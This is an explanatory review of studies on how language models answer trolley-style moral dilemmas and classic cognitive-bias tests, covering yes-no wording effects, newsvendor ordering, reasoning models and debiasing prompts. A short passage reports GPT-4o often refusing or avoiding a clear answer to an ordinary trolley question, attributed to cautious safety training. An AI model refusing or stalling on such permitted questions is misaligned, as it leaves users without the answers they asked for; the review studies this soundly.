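OpenAI's models often recommended acting in two famous dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, about each dilemma 1,000 times. The questions were "Should I pull the lever?" and "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and each prompt requested a "yes" or "no" and the number of deaths.

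| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

People also distinguish between the two cases. Nonami, Ohtomo and colleagues (2026), in *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, asked 1,135 adults in Japan whether sacrificing one person to save five was right. About 51% said it was right in the trolley problem, and 21% said so in the footbridge dilemma.

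Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT became more utilitarian as its reasoning improved. But in both dilemmas, saving more lives requires both acting and answering "yes". The shift from GPT-4o to o1-mini could therefore reflect more concern for the number of deaths, less reluctance to act or a greater tendency to say "yes". A mirrored and reversed version of each dilemma would help separate these explanations.

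Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and varied the wording. One version reversed the order of "Yes or No". Another described the situation instead of only naming the dilemma, and a third asked whether the action was "morally permissible" instead of whether the user should do it. This table gives the share of "yes" answers for the trolley and then the footbridge, from 100 calls each:

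| Model | Original | Order reversed | Situation described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14%, 0% | 14%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 99%, 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100%, 7% | 88%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100%, 2% | 100%, 2% | 100%, 71% | 100%, 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86%, 5% | 94%, 6% | 94%, 43% | 97%, 9% |

GPT-4o rarely said "yes" to the trolley problem in its original wording, but always did when the prompt described the situation. With the original wording, it said "no" only 17% of the time, and most of its other answers were refusals or avoided a clear choice. It therefore rarely said "yes" mainly because it didn't give a clear answer. Counting every answer other than "yes" as a choice of inaction would wrongly suggest a large omission bias.

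Himmelreich attributes this reluctance to safety training, which makes the model cautious when a user requests advice, as in "Should I pull the lever?" That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o answered "yes" every time when the prompt described the situation. That prompt still included a request for advice and differed only in how it introduced the dilemma. The model may have been cautious only when the prompt gave no details of the situation.

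The "morally permissible" version is a less useful test of consistency, because an action can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o mini's jump from 7% to 92% on the footbridge is therefore not necessarily a contradiction. But Himmelreich also found that this model answered "yes" on the trolley problem even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may be weak evidence of its moral views. In Lee and colleagues' test, the same model often answered "no" to both questions in a pair, so the word it prefers evidently depends on the task.

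The answers also changed over time. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley question 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% of the time nine days later. Himmelreich used the same model version and prompt both times, and suspects that OpenAI changed the software it runs around the model. Repeating a question 1,000 times in one day would not reveal such changes.

### Option labels and newer models

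The labels on the options can matter as much as the wording of the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, the study Lin describes, Oh and Demberg (2025) relabelled the options in moral dilemmas and found that this small change could alter the models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured several of these effects separately in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues and more than 1.35 million calls. Huang asked in separate calls whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed that action, and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the prompt.

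Huang's main score is the share of calls in which a model supports the greater good when this requires a "yes", minus the share when it requires a "no". The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model leans towards "no". The model in the invented example above would score 0.20 − 0.60, or −0.40, if acting served the greater good.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most extreme score, −0.91, when it answered without reasoning and "yes" came first. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last for −0.21. With "no" printed first, the preference for the last option would favour "yes", so the score would be −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. Anyone testing only one order would have mistaken part of the position effect for a lean towards "no". Huang notes that some of the data for this model were incomplete.

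The OpenAI models had no comparable lean towards "no". GPT-5.6 Luna scored between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level of reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.01 without reasoning, 0.19 with a little and 0.11 with a lot, so it leaned slightly towards "yes" when it reasoned.

A score near zero can be misleading if the dilemmas are too easy for the model. Huang therefore had the models rate how acceptable each option was, and used the ratings to place each model's view of a dilemma, θ, on a scale from −1 to 1. The chance of supporting the greater good is then

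1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ ± m) ÷ s)),

where m is the push from the wording and s is small if the model answers decisively. Suppose that m and s are both 0.1. If θ is 0, the model has no preference, and changing the wording moves the chance from 27% to 73%. If θ is 0.8, the chance is above 99% under either wording, and the same push has almost no visible effect.

GPT-5.4 mini passed this check when it answered without reasoning. Wording should have the most influence when a model is close to undecided, as GPT-5.4 mini was on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, yet its answers hardly changed. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash had a low overall score partly because it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas.

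Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters did not reliably remove the problem. Huang found that GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning tended to affirm whatever the question proposed when "A" stood for "yes" and "B" for "no", with a score of 0.42. The effect remained when Huang used other symbols instead of letters. But when Huang reversed whole questions, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of only swapping "approve" and "oppose", the scores fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and were no longer clearly above zero.

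Letting the models answer in their own words worked better. Huang asked what they would do, and two other models independently classified the answers. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 answers, and in those cases they always agreed on which option the model had chosen. These decisions also closely matched the models' ratings of the options. People who ask ChatGPT for moral advice usually let it explain itself, so they may see less of the yes–no bias than one-word tests suggest. A preference for inaction could still affect such advice, because a model can recommend doing nothing without saying "no".

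## Do the biases persist in larger tests, in newer models and when the model reasons first?

Large tests from 2024 and 2025 found human-like biases in every model they covered, although a model could show one bias strongly and another hardly at all. The newest models did better in the few results available, with almost no errors on base rates and no sign of hindsight bias. Reasoning before answering reduced some biases in some models, but the best-controlled test found no overall reduction.

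### Thirty biases in 20 models

The anchoring test with the marketing manager comes from a set that Malberg and colleagues built to cover 30 biases. They ranked the 188 biases in a published chart by how often management research mentions them and kept the top 30, after a few substitutions. GPT-4o wrote 200 scenarios, each with a manager, an industry and a decision, and filled the gaps in the researchers' templates. With five versions of the test for each bias in each scenario, there were 30,000 tests. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

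The 20 models could reason freely before choosing an option, and a second prompt then extracted the choice. These are the average scores for some of the biases, on the scale from −1 to 1:

| Bias | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | All 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias (wanting facts that can't change the decision) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Survivorship bias (judging only from the cases that succeeded) | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
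| Framing | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Anchoring | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Loss aversion | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Bandwagon effect (following the majority) | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

OpenAI's models did not become steadily more or less biased. GPT-4o had much more survivorship bias than GPT-3.5 Turbo and less hyperbolic discounting. It also scored close to zero on the endowment effect, which GPT-4 had shown about as strongly as possible in the raffle ticket test. The models preferred change on the only two biases with strongly negative averages across the 20 models: status quo bias and the disposition effect, which is people's tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen.

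Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's overall bias and its size or general ability. However, their measure of overall bias averages the size of each test score and ignores the direction, so erratic answers also raise it. The 20 models scored between 0.32 and 0.41, while the program that picked options at random scored 0.54 despite having no bias. The average scores for single biases, like those in the table, are more informative because random errors tend to cancel out.

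### Eight biases in 45 models

For *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates by hand, covering eight biases. A program filled in each template in 25 ways, and the researchers presented every result at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with background facts and instructions. They tested 45 models, which gave more than 2.8 million free-text answers, and another program identified the option each one favoured.

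The share of answers that matched the biased option ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 57.3% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1's share was nearly the same as o4-mini's, at 17.9%. Models rarely gave the biased answer in tests of confirmation bias and availability bias. They gave it most often in tests of representativeness, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype.

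These percentages are harder to interpret than Malberg and colleagues' scores because there is no neutral prompt for comparison. A model that guesses will often pick the biased option by chance, which may account for much of the 57.3%. Some of the "biased" answers are also defensible. One example describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in smart clothes. Guessing that the smartly dressed person is the therapist counts as bias, although clothes are evidence about someone's job. In another, choosing a certain 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average counts as bias, but it may be ordinary risk aversion.

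Larger models gave fewer biased answers, up to a point. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57% at 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 39% at 7 billion and 31% at 32 billion, and was still 31% at 72 billion.

More detailed prompts usually reduced bias. Averaged over all the models, biased answers on availability fell from 28% with the least detailed prompts to 13% with the second most detailed. But overattribution, blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain, rose from 33% to 48% at the middle level of detail. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra details drew attention to the misleading part of the story. The more detailed prompts also asked for objective and accurate answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the details from that of the instructions.

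### English, Hebrew and Russian

Nearly all of this research is in English. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave three questions in English, Hebrew and Russian to 169 people and to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was whether R is more common as the first or the third letter of a word. The third position is more common in all three languages, but words that begin with R come to mind more easily. Another was whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. The last was a version of Wason's card task in which an airline agent must check that passengers flying abroad have a passport.

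| Question | Respondent | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of R | People | 24% | 24% | 36% |
| | GPT-4o | 59% | 71% | 94% |
| "Yes" or "no" | People | 28% | 67% | 19% |
| | GPT-4o | 3% | 84% | 92% |
| Passport rule | People | 19% | 29% | 49% |
| | GPT-4o | 84% | 88% | 45% |

GPT-4o succeeded on the passport rule in English and Hebrew, a large change from June 2023, when GPT-4 failed the card task even with a business story. GPT-4o's score dropped to 45% in Russian, but this is not a general effect of the language, since Claude got at least 93% right in every language and Gemini got everything right.

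The word questions are weaker evidence of bias. Language models process text in tokens, not letters, so a mistake about the letter R may come from poor access to spelling. The correct answer to the other question is "no" in English and Hebrew but "yes" in Russian, according to the text collections that Grander and colleagues used. GPT-4o could have scored 3% in English and 92% in Russian by giving the same answer in both. With one question per task, a quirk in one translation could also produce a large difference. The results still show that a test in English can't establish how a model will answer in other languages.

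### How many units should a newsvendor order?

In most bias tests, a model answers a question once. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Jifei Liu, Zhi Chen and Yuanguang Zhong had models make the same kind of decision repeatedly, with feedback. The newsvendor problem is to decide how much stock to buy before knowing the demand. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much leaves unsold stock.

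Suppose each unit costs c and sells for p, and unsold units are worth nothing. Another unit is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling, multiplied by p, is more than c. The best order q is therefore the one for which

P(demand ≤ q) = (p − c) ÷ p.

Suppose the price is 12 francs, the cost is 3, and demand is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units. The fourth unit sells if demand is 4 or 5, which is a 40% chance, so it brings in 4.80 francs on average and is worth buying. The fifth has a 20% chance and brings in only 2.40, less than its cost, so the best order is 4. The formula gives a target of (12 − 3) ÷ 12, or 75%, and 4 is the smallest order that covers demand at least 75% of the time. If the cost rises to 9, the target falls to 25% and the best order is 2.

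In the experiment, each unit sold for 12 francs and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order was 225 units when a unit cost 3 francs and 75 when it cost 9. People tend to order too close to the middle of the range in both cases.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small open model LLaMA-8B over 15 rounds, and repeated each condition ten times with different demand. In every round, the model explained its reasoning and placed an order. It then learned the actual demand and its profit. There were three conditions. In one, the model had no formula. In another, the prompt included it. In the last, the prompt also included the formula, but demand ran from 901 to 1,200, so any order within that range would make a profit. These are the average orders in the first and last conditions:

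| Condition | Best order | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formula, cost 3 | 225 | 177 | 182 | 176 | 148 |
| No formula, cost 9 | 75 | 134 | 175 | 169 | 158 |
| Formula and high demand, cost 3 | 1,125 | not tested | 1,112 | 1,126 | 1,002 |
| Formula and high demand, cost 9 | 975 | not tested | 980 | 976 | 1,001 |

Without the formula, GPT-4 ordered almost the same amount whether a unit cost 3 francs or 9. At the higher cost, its error was 70% larger than people's. Ordering 175 units every round, about what GPT-4 ordered, would lose an average of about 84 francs a round. Ordering 134, as people did, would earn about 46, and the best order would earn about 114.

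The researchers also tried demand that clustered around the middle or had a long upper tail. With both patterns, GPT-4 came within 3 units of the best order at the lower cost, probably because the best order happened to be close to what it usually ordered, not because it had calculated the answer. Its average orders stayed between 164 and 182 in all six combinations of cost and demand pattern.

The models also chased demand, moving their orders towards the last round's demand even though each round's demand was independent. After the largest misses, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did this in 83% to 100% of cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. GPT-4o once ordered 230 units after seeing high demand, when the best order was 75.

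Supplying the formula removed most of the error for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the last condition, which also raised the range of demand, GPT-4's error at the higher cost fell from 100 units to 5 and GPT-4o's from 94 to 1. The errors are comparable because the range was equally wide, but part of the improvement could come from its being higher. LLaMA-8B did not benefit reliably and made arithmetic mistakes. For the condition that added only the formula, the researchers report trends instead of average orders. GPT-4o's error barely changed from round to round, while GPT-4's grew by about 1.2 units a round in one setting.

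GPT-4 sometimes worked out the best order and then chose a different one. In one reply, it noted that the formula gave 225 and added, "I adjust to 210 to mitigate surplus risk". The researchers attribute this reply to the condition with a cost of 9, where the best order is 75, so either they mislabelled it or GPT-4 had already misapplied the formula. GPT-4 also wrote about managing risk when every order was profitable. The researchers take this as evidence of a bias unrelated to risk, but profit still varied with demand, so a cautious seller could have a reason to order slightly less. GPT-4's average order of 1,112 would reduce average profit by less than 5 francs a round, out of more than 9,000.

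The researchers describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which GPT-4, which they consider more sophisticated, was less rational than the newer GPT-4o. The results fit that description only when the models had the formula. Without it, the two were about equally far from the best order. Zhi Chen says in CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* that biases persist in the newer models the team has tested since, though not always for the same reasons. The article gives no figures for those models.

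*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports a similar gap in financial advice. The models estimated probabilities almost correctly in an investment experiment, but irrelevant cues still changed what they recommended.

### Does reasoning remove the biases?

Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist framing better than similar models but have no comparable advantage on other biases. Their own figures are less tidy. This table gives the share of biased answers for two ordinary models and for reasoning models of the same size from the same families:

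| Bias | Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ 32B (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 28% | 22% | 35% | 38% |
| Availability | 5% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Confirmation | 8% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Framing | 40% | 18% | 30% | 28% |
| Interpretation | 29% | 13% | 33% | 20% |
| Overattribution | 42% | 38% | 16% | 27% |
| Prospect theory | 34% | 23% | 37% | 31% |
| Representativeness | 60% | 41% | 49% | 58% |

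QwQ gave fewer biased answers on every bias, and it improved nearly as much on representativeness as on framing. The DeepSeek model did better than Llama on interpretation (reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event) but worse on overattribution and representativeness. The models in each pair also had different training, so reasoning may not have caused any of these differences.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) ran a cleaner test by switching reasoning on and off within the same model, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kraishan also compared two models that always reason, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen3, with ordinary models from the same families. The study used 30 tests from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases, and sent each prompt ten times.

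Reasoning did not reduce the average size of the shifts in any family. For GPT-5.1, the average was 0.24 without reasoning and 0.30 with it, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the options. Across the four families, the difference was 0.03 and could easily be due to chance. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the shifts either, but the study couldn't test much of it. GPT-5.1 used only about 118 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, however high Kraishan set the limit, and Claude averaged at most 620.

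Kraishan also reports that most of the biases went in the opposite direction to human biases. Anchoring averaged 0.16, which is in the human direction, but framing averaged −0.34 and loss aversion −0.59. Malberg and colleagues had found 0.41 for framing and 0.33 for loss aversion on tests from the same collection. Kraishan suggests that training newer models to give rational answers may have made them overcorrect.

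The scoring may be a simpler explanation. Kraishan's published formula reverses the subtraction in Malberg and colleagues' bias score but keeps the same k, the 1 or −1 that sets the sign. Unless Kraishan also reversed k, many human-like shifts would come out negative. The reversed subtraction alone wouldn't explain why anchoring stayed positive, so the direction of all six biases is uncertain until someone checks the scoring. The comparison of reasoning with no reasoning is safer because it uses only the size of each shift.

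Other evidence on anchoring is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that Takenami and colleagues found reasoning models less prone to anchoring in price negotiations. It also reports that Lou and Sun found anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the models to ignore the anchor.

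### The newest models

Jhang's own experiments cover some of the most recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The base-rate scenarios resembled the disease problem, with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, but they were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The models' answers were so close to the correct probabilities that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests.

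Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning what happened, that it was more predictable than it really was. Jhang asked models how likely an outcome was. In separate calls, Jhang revealed that the outcome had happened and asked the model to ignore this. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates after learning the outcome, the opposite of the human bias. Labelling an option as the default, while stating that the label was random, had no reliable effect on any model tested this way. Advice from an informed adviser had a large effect, which is sensible.

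The anchoring test was less conclusive. Anchors from a random number generator barely changed the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, but the questions were factual, and GPT-6.1 Sol often knew the answer. The estimates of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, shifted almost as much as the anchors did.

On problems like Linda's, the models were mostly consistent but did better when the related statements were shown together. Rating the statements in separate calls raised their estimates for the combined statement by 2 to 3 percentage points relative to its less likely part. Jhang also cites Imannezhad and colleagues (2026), who found that 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements broke the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5% of people's.

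The wording of a problem can also affect a model without changing its choice, so a test that records only choices can miss the effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tests Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option. Jev answered the bat-and-ball problem correctly in all 500 calls. In an edited framing problem, it chose the certain option in all 1,000 calls, whether the prompt described gains or losses. But the loss wording lowered the probability it gave the risky option by about 11 percentage points, although such wording usually makes people more likely to choose that option.

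Biases may also depend on how a model gets its information. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave ten models a page of search results and swapped the positions of a document supporting a wrong answer and one supporting the right answer. The order affected which answer nine models adopted by 8 to 66 percentage points. For the tenth, Anthropic's Claude Fable, too many answers were missing to establish even the direction of the effect. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the study detected an effect of order in only one. The two set-ups gave the models different amounts of evidence, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

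Nobody appears to have published results on a broad set of classic bias vignettes for the most capable current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Malberg and colleagues ran their full set of tests on models from 2024, and the newest models Knipper and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. GPT-5.1 has been given only 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests, and GPT-6.1 Sol has been given only Jhang's five experiments.

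### Can a prompt reduce the biases?

Prompting models to be less biased has had mixed results. *Behavioral Economics of AI* reports that telling models to make rational decisions reduces their biases. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 warnings against particular errors and found that the effect depended on the bias. Without the warnings, the models picked the first option in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. The warnings made their choices depend much less on position, improving the score on this bias by about 40 percentage points.

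For judgement biases such as anchoring and sunk costs, the warnings made the models slightly more biased, with their answers matching the ones they gave to the neutral prompt about 4 percentage points less often. One possible reason is that a model can easily act on a warning about the order of options, but can't work out the right estimate from a warning about anchoring.

Huang and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly, by subtracting a pattern associated with each type of bias. This reduced biased answers by 26% to 32% in the two open models. Llama's general abilities barely declined, but Qwen's scores on other tests fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers targeted judgement biases.

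Kraishan tried a more specific instruction to reduce anchoring, asking for every number in the prompt to be restated before answering. Anchoring scores fell on all five tests, but only by an average of 0.015 from about 0.16, and the change was not statistically significant. If the scoring was wrong, the instruction may have increased anchoring instead.

Jhang tested whether several estimates are better than one, as they can be when a person answers the same question twice. Each model gave five estimates with weights, and Jhang averaged them. This cut Qwen3 8B's anchoring by nearly two-thirds but increased it in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Sonnet 5.5's errors on base rates grew by about 1 percentage point.

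In a small pilot with four base-rate problems written as stories, GPT-4o mini's average error was 11 percentage points when it answered directly and 19 when it gave five estimates. The error was 6 points when the prompt asked for the starting probability, then the effect of the evidence, then the final answer. Like the newsvendor formula, that prompt gave the model a procedure to follow.

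## Why are the biases weaker when the answer can be calculated?

Models seem to avoid human biases mainly when they recognise a question as a calculation they know how to do. GPT-4 failed several problems that have a correct answer, so the existence of one is not enough. There are four main explanations for why the biases are weaker in calculation tasks than in judgement tasks, and more than one could be true.

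| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Explicit numbers lead the model to a formula it knows | Fewer errors when the wording makes the calculation explicit, even in a new story |
| Training rewards correct answers where someone can check them, and human approval where nobody can | Newer models become more accurate on checkable questions but not less human-like in their preferences |
| The model has seen the textbook problem and its solution | More errors when the problem is reworded |
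| Judgement tasks often lack an agreed norm | Some of the "bias" disappears when researchers use a better norm |

### Do explicit numbers lead to a formula?

Anton Ovchinnikov, who worked on the 18-bias study, favours the explanation based on formulas. When a decision has a clear right answer, AI is "better at finding the right formula than most people are", he says in *Can we trust AI to make better decisions than us*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

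The disease question is the best example. Its formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. If D means having the disease and + means testing positive, the rule is

P(D given +) = P(+ given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(+ given D) × P(D) + P(+ given not D) × P(not D)].

The top line is the share of all people who are ill and test positive. The bottom line is the share who test positive for any reason. The question supplies two of the numbers: 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, and 5% of healthy people test positive. It leaves out P(+ given D), the chance that the test catches a real case. If that chance is 100%, the answer is

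(1 × 0.001) ÷ (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.001 ÷ 0.05095, or about 2%.

The missing number makes little difference. If the test caught only 80% of real cases, the answer would be 1.6%.

ChatGPT's replies from early 2023 show that it used this rule. In the typical correct reply that Chen and colleagues print, it named the quantity (the "positive predictive value"), wrote out the formula and filled in the numbers. It also noted that the question omitted how many real cases the test catches. In one of its arithmetic mistakes, ChatGPT set out the right numbers but answered 16.67%, which is roughly the result of using 0.5% instead of 5% in the formula. It may have misplaced a decimal point, but it did not ignore the base rate.

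The Linda problem depends on a simpler rule. The probability that two things are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

P(A and B) can't be more than P(A), because P(B given A) can't be more than 1. But the question contains no numbers and asks for a ranking of descriptions, and ChatGPT made the same error humans make in all ten early conversations.

The mathematics of the Linda problem is easier to see when it is put in terms of frequencies. In a 1988 study, Klaus Fiedler asked people how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement. Only 22% made the error of giving a larger second number. ChatGPT tended to refuse to guess the numbers, so Chen and colleagues called them X and Y and asked how they were related. ChatGPT correctly said that X is at least as large as Y in two of ten conversations. In the other eight,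 it said that nobody could tell without more information. It typically argued that X might be smaller because some feminists are not bank tellers, which is irrelevant because Y counts only feminists who are bank tellers. Its average stated confidence was still 100%.

Chen and colleagues regard this as a smaller improvement than the one in people. It is small when measured by correct answers, but none of the ten replies claimed that Y was larger. The human error therefore fell from ten conversations in ten to none, though a different error mostly replaced it. The new wording seems to have stopped ChatGPT from judging Linda's character without reliably leading it to the rule. It also let ChatGPT avoid committing to an answer, which the ranking did not.

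The bus-stop problem gives further support. In the June 2023 tests, the odds of an error were about a sixth as high in the inventory version as in the original, and about a third as high in the operations version. The inventory version asks how many ways a manager can select exactly r of 10 suppliers, which is almost the textbook definition of the quantity to calculate, whereas the original asks about "patterns" of stops.

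ChatGPT could also treat the same question as a calculation in one conversation and as a matter of preference in another. Asked in early 2023 whether it would rather have $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, it favoured the gamble in four conversations and the sure sum in four, and had no preference in two. In the typical reply favouring the gamble, it compared the expected value of $3,200 with $3,000. In the typical reply favouring the sure sum, it calculated nothing and said only that most people would rather have the certain money. It is not surprising that this answer resembled a human one, since ChatGPT was describing human preferences.

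### What does training reward?

A developer can check a model's answer to the disease question against the correct one. No such check exists for advice on whether to keep a raffle ticket, so the developer has to rely on people's ratings. If the raters share a bias, they may reward answers that show it.

*Behavioral Economics of AI*, by Pietro Bini, Lin William Cong, Xing Huang and Lawrence Jin, comes closest to testing this explanation. The researchers asked 12 models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, asking each question 100 times. The models were released between 2022 and 2024, and the researchers chose a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (showing the usual human departure from rationality) or neither. "Rational" meant consistent with expected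 utility theory for preferences and with the laws of probability for beliefs.

These are the results for the large recent models:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older models showed less of a split between belief and preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions. Across the four companies, the large recent models gave rational answers 41 percentage points more often than the older models on belief questions and 23 points less often on preference questions. Compared with the small recent models, they gave rational answers 24 points more often on belief questions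 and 33 points less often on preference questions.

In one preference question, a $15 calculator is $5 cheaper at a shop five minutes' drive away. In a second version, the calculator costs $125, but the saving and the drive are the same. People are more willing to make the trip for the $15 calculator, and GPT-4 showed this pattern 81% of the time. Another question offers a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People often take the $100 in the first choice but wait for the $110 in the second. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed this inconsistency every time, but GPT-4 was always consistent. The split between preferences and beliefs is therefore less clear for GPT-4 than for the other two models.

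Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF made the models' preferences more human-like, while more training data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. Their comparison can't separate these causes, because all 12 models had gone through RLHF and the newer ones also differed in size, data and design. Only experiments that compare a model before and after each stage of training can test these conjectures directly.

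Later models do not continue the trend in preferences. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models choose between gambles much as an expected-value maximiser would. They compared pairs of open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor. This supports the idea that rewarding correct answers reduces bias. But a choice between gambles is a preference and has no correct answer, so the benefit of mathematical training evidently extends beyond questions that have one. A model trained on mathematics may be more likely to treat a gamble as an arithmetic problem.

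GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on Wason's card task in June 2023, even though the answer is easy to check. This seems to count against this explanation, but raters have to know the right answer to reward it. None of Wason's 18 participants chose the right pair of cards, so ordinary raters might well have approved of a wrong pair. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

### Has ChatGPT memorised the answers?

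ChatGPT's training text almost certainly included the disease and bat-and-ball problems and their solutions. If it had only repeated those solutions, it should have done much worse on the business versions that Chen and colleagues wrote.

GPT-4 answered the disease question correctly in every call in all three contexts, and it did as well on the operations version of the cognitive reflection test as on the original. GPT-3.5's results are less clear. Its accuracy fell somewhat on the operations version of the disease question. On the three reflection questions, the differences between the original and inventory versions were not statistically significant, but with 30 calls per version the experiment could have missed a moderate decline. Chen and colleagues report no strong evidence of better performance on the familiar wording. Models made fewer mistakes on the business versions of the bus-stop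 problem than on the original, which is the opposite of what memorised answers would produce.

A model can also memorise a type of problem instead of a particular answer. The business versions keep the structure of the originals, so they don't rule this out, and GPT-4's answer of 2% to the question about returned phones suggests that it did this. Memorising a type of problem is hard to distinguish from using a formula, because knowing a formula is also a kind of memory.

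In June 2023, GPT-4 still made the usual human mistakes on the Linda problem and the four cards, even though these are among the best-known problems in psychology and many books and web pages explain the correct answers. Those explanations also describe the mistakes, often at length, so a model could have learned the mistakes from them.

Memory might nevertheless explain part of the split between preferences and beliefs. Textbooks that discuss the disease problem give the correct answer, but when they discuss a choice between gambles, they usually report what most people chose. If larger models memorize more of their training text, they should give more correct answers about beliefs and more human-like answers about preferences, as Bini and colleagues found. This explanation doesn't require RLHF. Most of their questions come directly from well-known studies, so their results can't rule it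 out.

Evidence from less familiar questions is mixed. GPT-4's ambiguity aversion reversed when fruit replaced the coloured balls, which might mean its original answer came from memory. But GPT-4 still showed the endowment effect in both business versions, and GPT-3 showed some human biases across more than 13,000 gambles, far too many to have memorised. A better test would repeat the preference questions with new stories and amounts in models of several sizes. If memory is responsible, the larger models should lose their human-like preferences on the new questions.

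### How much of the gap comes from the norm?

Researchers agree that the answer to the disease question is about 2%, but they don't agree on the right answers to many judgement tasks. Judging by a poor standard can make a sensible answer look biased.

In one of the 18 tests, a player is forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun but can pay to have one bullet removed. The question is whether going from four bullets to three is worth as much as going from one to none. Each change lowers the chance of death by one in six, so Chen and colleagues treat paying the same for both as the unbiased answer. Most people would pay more to remove the last bullet.

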